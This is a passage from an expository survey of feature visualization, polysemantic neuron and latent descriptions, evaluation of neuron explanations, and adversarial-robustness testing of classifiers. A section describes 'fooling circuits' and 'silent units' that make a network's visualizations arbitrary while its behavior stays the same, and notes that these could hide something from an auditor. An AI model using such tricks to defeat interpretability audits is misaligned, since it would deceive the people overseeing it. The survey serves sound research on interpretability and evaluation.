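The term needs a measure of how similar two images are. A channel is one detector applied at every position in the image, so each channel produces a whole grid of activations. For each image, the program computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of channels i and j:

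G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of [activation of i at (x, y) × activation of j at (x, y)]

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The program then unrolls each table into a long list of numbers, written vec(G), and compares the lists for every pair of images p and q:

C = − Σ over p, Σ over q ≠ p of [vec(G_p) · vec(G_q)] / (‖vec(G_p)‖ × ‖vec(G_q)‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which equals 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. With two images, the sum counts the pair twice, so C is −2 if their tables match and 0 if they don't overlap. The search maximizes C together with the activations.

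A Gram matrix sums over all positions, so it records which patterns occur together but not where. Moving a patch of fur from the left of the image to the right barely changes the matrix, so the term gives almost no reward for this kind of near-copy.

Fur appeared in all the varied images for unit 143 in mixed4a. The diversity term used to produce those images is based on Gram matrices, which come from research on copying artistic style and mostly capture texture, so it directly penalizes a texture that all the images share. Since fur appeared anyway, the unit probably requires fur to activate strongly, which strengthens the case that it detects fur. The evidence is weaker if the diversity term had a low weight, because a shared texture would then remain whether or not the unit required it.

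For other units, the term revealed more variety. Unit 97 in the same layer responds to four curved patterns, and unit 9 in a later layer, mixed5a, responds to several types of ball. This kind of search also found the cats, foxes and cars that unit 55 responds to.

Olah and colleagues note that their method's pressure to make images differ can add things that have nothing to do with the unit, such as eyes. An eye that appears in only one image of a set may be there just to set that image apart. For unit 143, the images without eyes are therefore more informative, because they show that the unit can respond strongly when no eyes are present.

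The other objection is that the images may not differ in ways people find natural. For the ball unit, we would like separate, clear images of a soccer ball, a golf ball and a tennis ball, but nothing in the search makes it divide them that way. Olah and colleagues think that clustering photographs divides features more naturally, but may reveal less about how the model will behave on other data.

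### Inputs that vary without falling into kinds

Some features respond to a continuous range of inputs with no separate facets. The standard example is the complex cell, which Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex. It responds best to stripes of a particular width and orientation, regardless of their phase, which is the position of the dark and light bands. A simple cell also responds best to stripes of a particular width and orientation, but only if they have the right phase.

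Cadena and colleagues show in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* that a plain search can't distinguish between these two cells. In a realistic model of a complex cell, one phase works slightly better than the rest, but every phase produces more than 80% of the maximum response. When they searched for six images without a diversity term, four ended at the single best image. The result is one striped patch, as for a simple cell. The second premise is strictly true here, because only one input is the best, but the patch misleads because many other inputs are nearly as good.

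The example also shows that dismissing small variations as trivial is risky. A complex cell differs from a simple cell mainly in that its response barely changes when the stripes shift, even though the shift looks minor.

The diversity term used by Cadena and colleagues rewards the distance between the two most similar images in a set, not the average distance over all pairs. Suppose six images differ only in phase, measured around a 360° circle. If three sit at 0° and three at 180°, the average distance between pairs is 108°. If the six are evenly spaced, 60° apart, the average is also 108°. Cadena and colleagues state that the two clumps score higher, but measured in degrees they tie. Maximizing the average therefore doesn't favor six different images over two sets of three copies. Maximizing the smallest distance does, because that distance is 0° for the copies and 60° for the evenly spaced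 images. The 2017 term adds up all the pairs, so it may sometimes have the same weakness.

Cadena and colleagues then applied their method to VGG-19, another image classifier. In one early layer with 256 units, they could at least double the smallest distance between images, and for some units increase it 100-fold, compared with searches that differed only in their random starts. The average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum, so the random-start searches had missed much of the variety. A network with the same design but random weights showed much less variety, so most of it comes from training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, at any position and angle. This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues not seeing facets in the earliest layers of their network, since a grid at every possible angle is a smooth range of inputs rather than a set of separate facets.

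Brain cells behave in similar ways. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, trained a network to predict how individual neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to images. For each neuron, they built 20 images that differed as much as possible while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the best image's. When they showed these to the mice, the responses of 500 neurons averaged 75% of the response to the best image. Randomly changed versions of the best image produced only 55% of the response to the 20 varied images, even though they differed less from the best image. Many neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but responded to any piece of a certain texture in the other. For this test, Ding and colleagues chose neurons whose images varied a lot. Across all the neurons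 they modeled, variety ranged continuously from almost none to a great deal, so any cutoff for saying that a neuron has several facets would be arbitrary.

### Separating the mixture

More recent methods mostly return to photographs. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) scores an image by how closely its activations match those of a set of reference photographs, usually 50, rather than by the unit's activation. The method records the photographs' activations in several layers, sorts the values in each channel, and averages them across the photographs. It then adjusts a new image until its own sorted values match these averages. An image crowded with copies of a dog's head would have too many high values, so the search avoids the repetition that spoils many older visualizations. For hidden units, the references are the image patches that activate the unit most, and the method gives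 more weight to activity that contributes to the unit's response.

VITAL produces images that activate units strongly, even though it doesn't aim for high activation. Görgün and colleagues tested 90 hidden units, comparing generated images with the 50 real images that activated each unit most. VITAL's images had the higher activation in 56% of comparisons. The figure was 26% for MACO, a 2023 method that maximizes activation but keeps the image's wave patterns at typical strengths.

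If the references mix burritos with dogs, however, averaging their activations will blend the two. For polysemantic units, Görgün and colleagues therefore cluster 1,000 patches first and generate a separate image for each cluster. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, they separated channel 485 into burritos and dogs' bodies, and channel 909 into mattresses and race cars. Channel 1524 yielded a submarine, a lotion bottle and a bulbul (a songbird). These examples were selected, so they don't show how many of the network's channels are mixed. Like multifaceted feature visualization, the method can only find facets that occur in the photographs.

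Other researchers split the unit itself. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) replaces a mixed channel with several new ones that each respond to a single concept, so an ordinary search can produce an image for each. *DUNE* (2026) does this without changing what the network computes. It groups the inputs that most strongly activate a unit according to which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation. Each group gets its own subunit, and the subunits' activations always add up to the original unit's activation. In an invented example, if the original activation for a photograph of a car is 8, a car subunit might supply 7 and a cat subunit 1. Each subunit can then have its own exemplar, although a subunit for cars may still respond to cars of many shapes and colors.

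All of these methods divide a unit's inputs into groups. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to test whether such groups are real. They took the 50 image patches that activated each channel most, used another model to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and looked for the best division into two to five clusters. They then compared the quality of the clusters with what chance would produce.

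Their chance baseline for the shape of the clusters doesn't work, because they created it by rotating all the points together in random directions, which leaves every distance between points unchanged. The rotated clusters are exactly as tight and well separated as the originals, so this part of the test compares the clusters with themselves. A useful baseline would scatter the points in a single cloud with a similar overall spread. Two other parts of the index, which check whether the clusters match category labels and whether each has a clear name, don't have this flaw. But a unit for dogs could pass both if its clusters matched different breeds, so passing them doesn't show whether a unit responds to one varied concept or several unrelated ones. And because Gupta and Kumar never consider a single cluster, their procedure can't show that a channel has only one facet.

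### Latents with a varied vocabulary

In language models, each latent of a sparse autoencoder is supposed to correspond to one concept, which would solve the problem of unrelated facets, but that concept may still take many forms. *ContextBench* sorts 205 latents from two language models by how varied the words that activate them are. The 81 latents in the low group respond to inputs such as the word "off" or an opening brace in code. The 67 in the middle group include one for pronouns, and the 57 in the high group respond to inputs such as German text or a joyful mood.

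The benchmark sorts latents by the variety of words that activate them, by how often they fire, and by whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Of these properties, variety made the most difference to how strongly the generated prompts activated a latent, relative to the best passage from a dataset. The search methods' advantage grew with variety, while dataset passages and prompts written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, stayed low. One explanation is that a few top passages cover only some of the inputs that a varied latent responds to. Another is that when many words activate a latent, a search can pack several of them into one prompt. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

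The descriptions of two latents were wrong in opposite directions. The top dataset passages for one suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the searches found stronger prompts about famous people of the past, so the description was too narrow. The other latent responds mostly to the digit "1". Its description on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs latents, was misleading, and GPT-4o wrote weak prompts because it relied on that description and the top passages. The searches used the activation itself and found specific inputs that activated the latent strongly.

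The variety of words a latent responds to is only a rough sign of whether it has several facets. A latent for German text responds to thousands of words, but one description covers them all. A latent that responds only to the word "bank" would have a narrow vocabulary, even if it responded to both the river and the financial senses.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) looks for facets by grouping passages by meaning. For each neuron or latent, the method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% by average activation and divides them into five clusters. A large language model then describes each cluster from its 20 strongest passages, with the most active words highlighted. One neuron near the end of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had previously been labeled "possibly monosemantic", meaning it seemed to respond to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions for it include quantities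 and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an".

Clustering whole passages can create facets that don't exist. If a neuron responded only to the word "seven", recipes and football reports containing that word would probably end up in different clusters. The highlighting should help, because it marks "seven" as the active word in both for the language model, and similar descriptions lower the neuron's polysemanticity score. But the method always uses five clusters, so it would still produce five descriptions for this neuron.

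A test suggests that the five descriptions are not equally good. The researchers generated new text from each description and measured how often it activated the neuron more than unrelated text did, with 50% expected by chance. For GPT-2 XL, the five descriptions averaged 65%, compared with 52% for descriptions borrowed at random from other neurons. The best of the five reached 85%, but picking the best inflates the figure, since the best of the borrowed descriptions reached 65%. On average, the descriptions therefore capture something real about the neuron, but many of the five probably describe text that activates it little more than ordinary text does.

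## What the strongest input says about all the others

Suppose a researcher could reliably find the pictures that activate a unit most and least, and so knew its full range of activations. To describe the unit, she would still need the third premise, that its response to the strongest input is evidence of how it responds to inputs that activate it less.

Suppose two units respond to dog fur, and let x be the share of a picture that fur covers. Both responses rise from 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 1. Unit A barely responds until fur nearly fills the picture. Its response rises in a straight line to 0.1 at x = 0.9, then steeply to 1. Unit B responds strongly to even a little fur, rising steeply to 0.9 at x = 0.1, then slowly to 1.

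| Share of the picture covered by fur | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of unit A | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Response of unit B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1 |

A perfect search returns the same two pictures and the same two activations for both units. Anyone who has only these results must therefore predict the same response for both. For a half-covered picture, any such prediction will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of the units, which is no better than guessing 0.5 without looking at the pictures.

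In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They treat a visualization as the best input, the worst input and the activation for each. A decoder is any rule, followed by a person or a program, that uses this information to predict the activation for every other input. A trivial decoder always predicts the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, so its error never exceeds half the range. Their main theorem is that no decoder can guarantee a smaller error, because for any decoder and any unit, there is some unit with exactly the same visualization for which the decoder's worst error is at least half the range. A second theorem extends this result to the easier task of predicting only whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

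The proof uses a pair of functions much like A and B, but with flat stretches, so they reach the maximum at many inputs. A and B each have a single best input, so the problem arises even without ties. Moving the bends in A and B closer to x = 0 and x = 1 brings the unavoidable error arbitrarily close to half the range.

A and B are 0.89 apart at every x from 0.1 to 0.9, so no prediction is good for both, whether we judge a decoder by its worst error or its average error. The worst error alone may seem a harsh test, because a prediction could be excellent for nearly every input and still fail.

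### What one would have to know already

The theorems still hold for someone who knows that a unit's response is monotonic (more fur never lowers it), that it consists of straight pieces, or that a network of two neurons can compute it. A and B both have all three properties.

Geirhos and colleagues find a full guarantee only for very simple functions. Two points completely determine a straight line in a single variable, and a constant function is even easier. A known limit on steepness can also help. If the response to fur can't rise faster than 1 per unit of x, it has to follow the straight line from 0 to 1. If it can rise twice as fast, guessing the midpoint again gives the best possible guarantee. Convexity, which means the curve only bends upward, helps a little. It rules out unit B, and the response to a half-covered picture must then lie between 0 and 0.5, but they prove that the error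 can still reach a quarter of the range.

With two or more variables, the strongest input may not determine how a unit responds to other inputs, even if the unit computes a plain weighted sum. Suppose a picture has two pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One unit computes 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1 and another computes 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9. For both, the best picture has p white and q black, with an activation of 1, and the worst is the reverse, with an activation of 0. But if both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The best picture shows whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much.

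A strong enough penalty on the squared distance from mid-gray would help here. In the best picture for the first unit, p would then be nine times as far from gray as q, which reveals the weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention that penalties could make such units predictable. Real units are rarely this simple, though.

### New pictures, same behavior

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which the visualizations have nothing to do with how the units treat photographs. They started with Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, whose last layer has one unit per category. Suppose that F is the unit for feathers and D the unit for donuts. They trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for the kind of image that arises during a visualization search. A new unit then computes

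max(0, D − 100·E) + max(0, F + 100·E − 100)

For a photograph with F = 8 and D = 3, E is 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 8. The new unit behaves exactly like the feather unit. During a search, E is 0, so the second term vanishes and the first equals D. The search therefore climbs toward a donut. (The number 100 is arbitrary, as long as it exceeds any activation of D or F.)

This "fooling circuit" changed the visualization of every unit in the last layer. The network's top-guess accuracy on test photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and that drop came from the classifier, which mislabels about one image in 200. With a small modification, the circuit can make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

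Geirhos and colleagues' other method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units to one layer of ResNet-50 with a threshold that only visualizations exceed. These "silent units" stay at zero for photographs but determine the image that the optimization produces. All 512 visualizations in the layer were nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change. When they repeated this on a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, some photographs activated units more than the visualizations did. They had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

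A company could in principle use such tricks to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this may rarely be plausible, and that an auditor who knows about a particular trick can easily detect it. The experiments matter more as proof that a network can work normally while its visualizations are arbitrary. Both tricks work because an optimized image is so unlike a photograph, which violates the fourth premise, that the exemplar resembles the inputs the claim is about. A and B don't depend on that violation, since a picture full of fur can be an ordinary photograph.

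To see whether something similar happens without sabotage, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes visualizations and photographs. They made ten visualizations for each of ten categories and, in every layer, measured how similar the activations were to those for photographs of the same category. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, so the activations for a "cat" visualization were about as unlike those for cat photographs as the activations for a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

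The visualizations' unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this difference. Geirhos and colleagues ran the same comparison on photographs of objects that belong to none of the network's categories. In most layers, two such photographs of the same kind of object were still much more alike than a visualization and a photograph of its category.

The result is good evidence that the network reaches a high "cat" activation by different routes in the two cases, but it covers only one network and one visualization method. Two unrelated photographs may activate many of the same units simply because both are photographs, so a visualization could share some features with cats and still score 0 because it lacks what photographs have in common. Passing the test wouldn't prove much either. If a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, the image would pass but wrongly suggest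 that the unit responds to cows.

### Are trained networks better behaved?

The theorems concern guarantees over whole classes of functions. For every unit that a decoder predicts well, there is another that it predicts badly, but training may never produce the second. One of the classes consists of trained networks, meaning that each fits some training data as well as possible, but that data can be anything, including data invented to produce a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, though they leave open how often it does.

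This exchange leaves out background knowledge, which is where good predictions come from. Someone who knows that dogs seldom fill a whole photograph has reason to expect a useful dog detector to behave more like B than like A. She may well be right, but she infers this from what she knows about photographs and training, not from the optimized picture.

In the study by Borowski and colleagues, people who had seen optimized images for real units correctly picked the more strongly activating of two photographs 82% of the time. This is consistent with the second theorem because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, people's assumptions may happen to suit the units tested, and the same assumptions would fail on other units with the same visualizations.

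The test also provides little information about the middle of the range, because Borowski and colleagues took the two photographs from opposite ends of it. A photograph full of fur activates both A and B more than one without fur, so a person could score 100% on both units without being able to tell them apart. Borowski and colleagues chose the extremes to measure the best possible performance, and they warn that the result may not hold for less extreme photographs. Even on this easy task, accuracy in their second experiment was only 72% with optimized images, compared with 91% with natural ones, and experts did no better than lay people.

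People did better when they also saw images that activated the unit least, and three participants said these images were important to their decisions. The least activating images may matter even more in brains. According to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily by default, and particular features suppress them. To describe such neurons in monkeys, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through a model of each neuron and kept both the most and the least activating ones. They argue that the most activating photographs alone would capture only half of what these neurons encode.

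The patch experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues comes closer to the middle of the range, since covering part of a strongly activating photograph can lower the activation by a little or a lot. Optimized images raised accuracy from 60% to 68%. But two simple rules that ignore the unit each reached 63%. One always chooses the copy in which the main object stays visible, and the other chooses the copy whose patch hides the plainer part of the scene. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with optimized images and 73% with photographs. Accuracy tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies.

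The 82% and 68% come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder the middle is. Together, the experiments suggest that optimized pictures carry some information about trained networks, which is more than the theorems guarantee, but that people can't use it to predict much beyond large differences.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a hint about which units are easier to interpret. They took 84 units from an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, that had measured how well people understood each one. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and recorded how sharply the direction of climb turned from step to step. Units with straighter first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability). They call the evidence preliminary because they found no such relationship when they measured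 how far the whole path strayed from a straight line.

A visualization can still suggest what to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. For the two fur units, the visualization suggests testing fur, and a handful of pictures with 10%, 50% and 90% fur would then be enough to distinguish A from B.

### Ten top sentences

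Natural photographs helped people more than optimized images in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, and about as much in the patch experiment. They also pass the similarity test automatically because they are ordinary inputs. But researchers usually pick them from the top of the range, so the third premise remains as doubtful as before. In any dataset, A and B would have the same ten strongest photographs, the ones with the most fur. Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorems extend to lists of this kind. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both a unit's optimized images and its top natural images.

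*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* shows how this can go wrong in an ordinary network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found the apparent link between neuron 221 and song titles in questions from Quora. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated the neuron most began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Any one of these lists, seen alone, would have suggested a convincing label for the neuron.

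To find out how common this was, the researchers labeled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of the range or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for neurons and 82% of the top sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets, the fourth of which was a random sample of Wikipedia. The researchers labeled only 25 neurons, but they found patterns in arbitrary directions about as often as in neurons, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has its own function.

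Their explanation is that BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. If one question about a song activates a neuron strongly, other questions about songs probably will too, and the top ten will share a topic even if the neuron has nothing to do with it. Each dataset covers a different part of the language, so the top sentences share a different topic in each. Unusual sentences add to the problem. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10% of sentences. Annotators also varied a lot in how readily they saw patterns.

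The researchers did find more stable meanings when they looked at the whole range of activations. They sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups from lowest to highest activation and counted common words in each group. In the Quora data, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. In any one dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs had a steady trend like this, but only 1.9% had one in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a random ordering gives a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and in far fewer across all four.

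### Recall without precision

A description can fail by leaving out inputs that activate the unit, or by including inputs that don't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) measures the first failure with recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and the second with precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. A third measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do at least one.

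Suppose a unit activates on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and three people describe it in different ways. The figures are invented.

| Description | Photographs that fit | Of these, activating | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Poodle" | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| "Dog" | 125 | 95 | 95% | 76% | 73% |
| "Animal" | 2,000 | 100 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

"Dog" is the best description, but recall alone favors "animal" and precision alone favors "poodle". The most common way to check a description is to show people the strongest examples and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. "Animal" would get a perfect score, because nobody looks at the 1,900 animal photographs that don't activate the unit.

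Even recall is unreliable when it is measured on only the strongest photographs. If the top ten all show poodles, "poodle" also gets perfect recall, although it misses 80 of the 100 activating photographs. A single optimized picture of a poodle can't distinguish the three descriptions either, since all of them fit it.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by corrupting correct labels, either deleting half of them at random or adding false ones until there were twice as many. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. When they added false labels, recall did not drop noticeably for any neuron. Only five measures passed all their tests: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve.

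Mixing in a few random examples doesn't solve the problem. Some researchers compute the correlation on a sample that is half top examples and half random ones. With 25 of each, false labels noticeably lowered the correlation for only about 60% of neurons, compared with nearly all on the full data, because most features are rare. If a description wrongly includes 100 of 10,000 photographs, a random sample of 25 will miss all of these errors 78% of the time (0.99^25).

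Low precision also occurs in practice. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write text resembling the passages that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent responded. Many latents that seemed to have a clear meaning often failed to activate. Human raters confirmed that the generated text resembled the original passages, so poor imitations don't explain the failures. These latents must therefore activate on something narrower than their apparent meaning. The failures became more common, on average, as the autoencoders got wider.

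### Sampling the rest of the range

The obvious remedy is to look at weaker responses and at inputs that produce no response. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared several ways to choose the passages a language model uses to describe a latent. Descriptions scored significantly higher when the passages were drawn from the whole range of activations, at random or in fixed numbers from each level, than when they all came from the top. Showing the model 60 passages instead of 10 changed the average scores by no more than 0.04. Adding passages from the same part of the range therefore seems to help less than drawing them from across it.

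*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives a plausible reason. The top passages for a latent are often nearly identical, so the language model describes the exact wording they share rather than the latent's more general function. The paper now uses five top passages and five random ones from the remaining activations.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more thorough procedure. For each latent, the explaining model is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A second model must then use the description to tell activating examples from inactive ones in a separate set of articles. Some inactive examples are random, and others are harder because a similar latent responds to them. The harder ones are especially good at exposing descriptions that are too broad. For example, the description "animal" might be enough to tell a latent's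 activating examples from random text about tax law, but not from text about cats.

Researchers can also test one activation level at a time. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divides a latent's activations into ten levels and picks one at random. A language model sees four passages from that level and one that doesn't activate the latent, and has to find the odd one out. If it succeeds at the top level but fails at the third, the pattern visible in the strongest passages doesn't extend that far down. The test uses no written description of the latent, so poor wording can't affect the result.

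Estimating how well a description fits across all inputs also requires weighting the sample correctly. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculate that paying people to label a whole image dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. Uniform random sampling is cheaper but wasteful, because a small sample may contain no examples of a rare concept. They instead make images more likely to be drawn if they are likely to affect the correlation more, judging this from the neuron's activation and another model's guess about whether the description fits. Each image is then weighted to cancel out the uneven sampling, so an image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts one twentieth as much. This method needed about a thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling for similar accuracy.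 The half-top, half-random samples also favor strong activations, but they lack the weights to correct for this.

Even a well-weighted sample describes only the dataset it comes from. A thorough study of neuron 221 on Quora questions would not show how the neuron responds to novels, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares latents across four collections of text, but it still generates each explanation from the ten sentences with the highest activation.

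## What a successful or failed attack search shows

Safety testers often need to show only that a behavior can occur, how bad it can get, or that it is absent, rather than describe it fully. A single search supports some of these claims much better than others.

Suppose a tester searches for a prompt that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal someone's address. If she finds one and it works again when she repeats it, the chatbot has the fault, however crude the search or odd the prompt. If she finds nothing, the chatbot may be safe, or a search with different starting points or a larger budget may have succeeded, and she can't tell which from her results.

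How much a failed search should reassure a tester depends on the probability p that it would have found an existing fault. As long as the search raises no false alarms, a failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − p. Even odds drop to 1 to 10 if p is 0.9, but only to 0.95 to 1 if p is 0.05. Testers rarely know p. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019), which broke a published method for protecting image classifiers, therefore urges researchers to find out why their attacks fail before they call a defense effective.

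### Planting a fault to test the search

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong because of small changes that people barely notice. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses against such images, and most failed once somebody tried a stronger attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes testing the attack first, by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it.

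To test an attack, researchers keep every layer of the defended classifier except the last. They make copies of a photograph, some with small changes and others with the largest changes allowed, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. Once the layer separates them perfectly, every copy in the second group is an adversarial example, because its changes are within the allowed limit and it gets a different label from the original. The researchers then check whether the attack that the defense's inventors used can find these planted examples. They also try a similar number of random changes, since the attack's success proves little if random changes succeed too.

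The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because real adversarial examples can be harder to find than planted ones.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers for particular inputs and correct answers for almost all nearby inputs. They then attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Of the 260 errors planted this way, they kept the 206 that no attack found. The inputs have only 10 to 75 numbers, far fewer than a photograph, so a long search can miss an error even in a small space. In the two networks they examined more closely, changing each number by less than 0.001 restored the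 correct answer, on average. Because Zhou and colleagues selected errors that attacks miss, their results don't show how often attacks miss errors that arise in ordinary training.

Formal verification gives better support for an absence claim. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input within the allowed range gets the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues built their networks to test verifiers. They planted errors in the networks, and three well-known verifiers still "proved" that those errors did not exist. Two of the three relied on the same component, which mishandled one type of layer without warning. The verifiers also failed to reach a proof for many inputs without planted errors, even though the networks were tiny.

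### Similar values in distant places

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the allowed range around an image and repeats this step:

x(t+1) = P[x(t) + α · sign(∂L/∂x(t))]

L is the loss, which rises as the network's answer gets worse. The sign of the gradient determines whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, α is the step size, and P moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, researchers usually allow changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

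Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For any one image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, but the altered images were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range. The loss dipped along the straight line between two of them, so they were at separate peaks of similar height.

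In these experiments, the loss from one run was a good estimate of the highest loss that any of the 100,000 runs would reach. But the input from that run was only one of a great many different ways to alter the image, so it would be a poor basis for describing what fools the network.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher, isolated peak could still exist. If only 0.001% of starting points led to it, there would be a 37% chance that all 100,000 runs missed it. Later attacks suggest that their estimate of the value was slightly optimistic. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the group's CIFAR-10 network with their AutoAttack method. The network still labeled 44.0% of test images correctly, compared with the published 47.0%.

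### More steps, more starts or a different attack

Small differences in loss can matter because an image counts as broken only if its label changes. If only a few of the possible attack runs on a photograph would change its label, a single run will probably fail and make the photograph look safe.

Running an attack only once per image can make a model look more robust than it is. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack. Using 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 57.2%, so the search seemed to have found all it could. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and lowered accuracy to 52.9%.

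Mosbach used 1,000 test images, and chance typically shifts accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points in a sample that small. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 54.9% on the full test set of 10,000 images. The true effect of restarts may therefore be smaller than the 4.3-point drop from 57.2% to 52.9%. Still, both results show that the single-start attack had missed errors. When more steps stop helping, the search has probably reached a local maximum, but it may have missed others.

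Random restarts are also less varied than they seem. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) compared the network's outputs at different starting points. The outputs for random points around an image were 0.38 apart on average. They then chose a random direction in the network's outputs and took two steps that moved the outputs as far as possible in that direction, which raised the average distance to 6.41.

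An attack on one of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 networks, using 20 starts per image, reduced accuracy to 46.06% with random starts and to 44.45% with starts chosen to differ in ways the network responds to. Both versions used the same amount of computation. An earlier, carefully tuned attack with random starts needed 180 restarts of 1,000 steps to reach 44.51%, or 450 times as many steps in total. A few starts that differ in ways the network responds to can therefore replace many that differ only in their pixels.

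AutoAttack varies the search by combining four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification, and one tries random changes without using gradients. Two of the four attacks aim at nine different wrong labels in turn instead of relying on many random restarts. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks and got lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases.

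For one network, the first of the four attacks left accuracy at 89.5%, while another reduced it to zero. Anyone who had used only the first would have thought the network almost invulnerable. Such failures can occur when a network is so confident that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, which gives the search no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on another network by dividing all its output scores by a constant, which made the attack far more effective without changing any of the network's answers.

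### How researchers use restarts now

RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attacks, still uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on its largest track. Researchers who run projected gradient descent themselves often use only a few restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses three restarts of 20 steps and keeps the worst result for each image.

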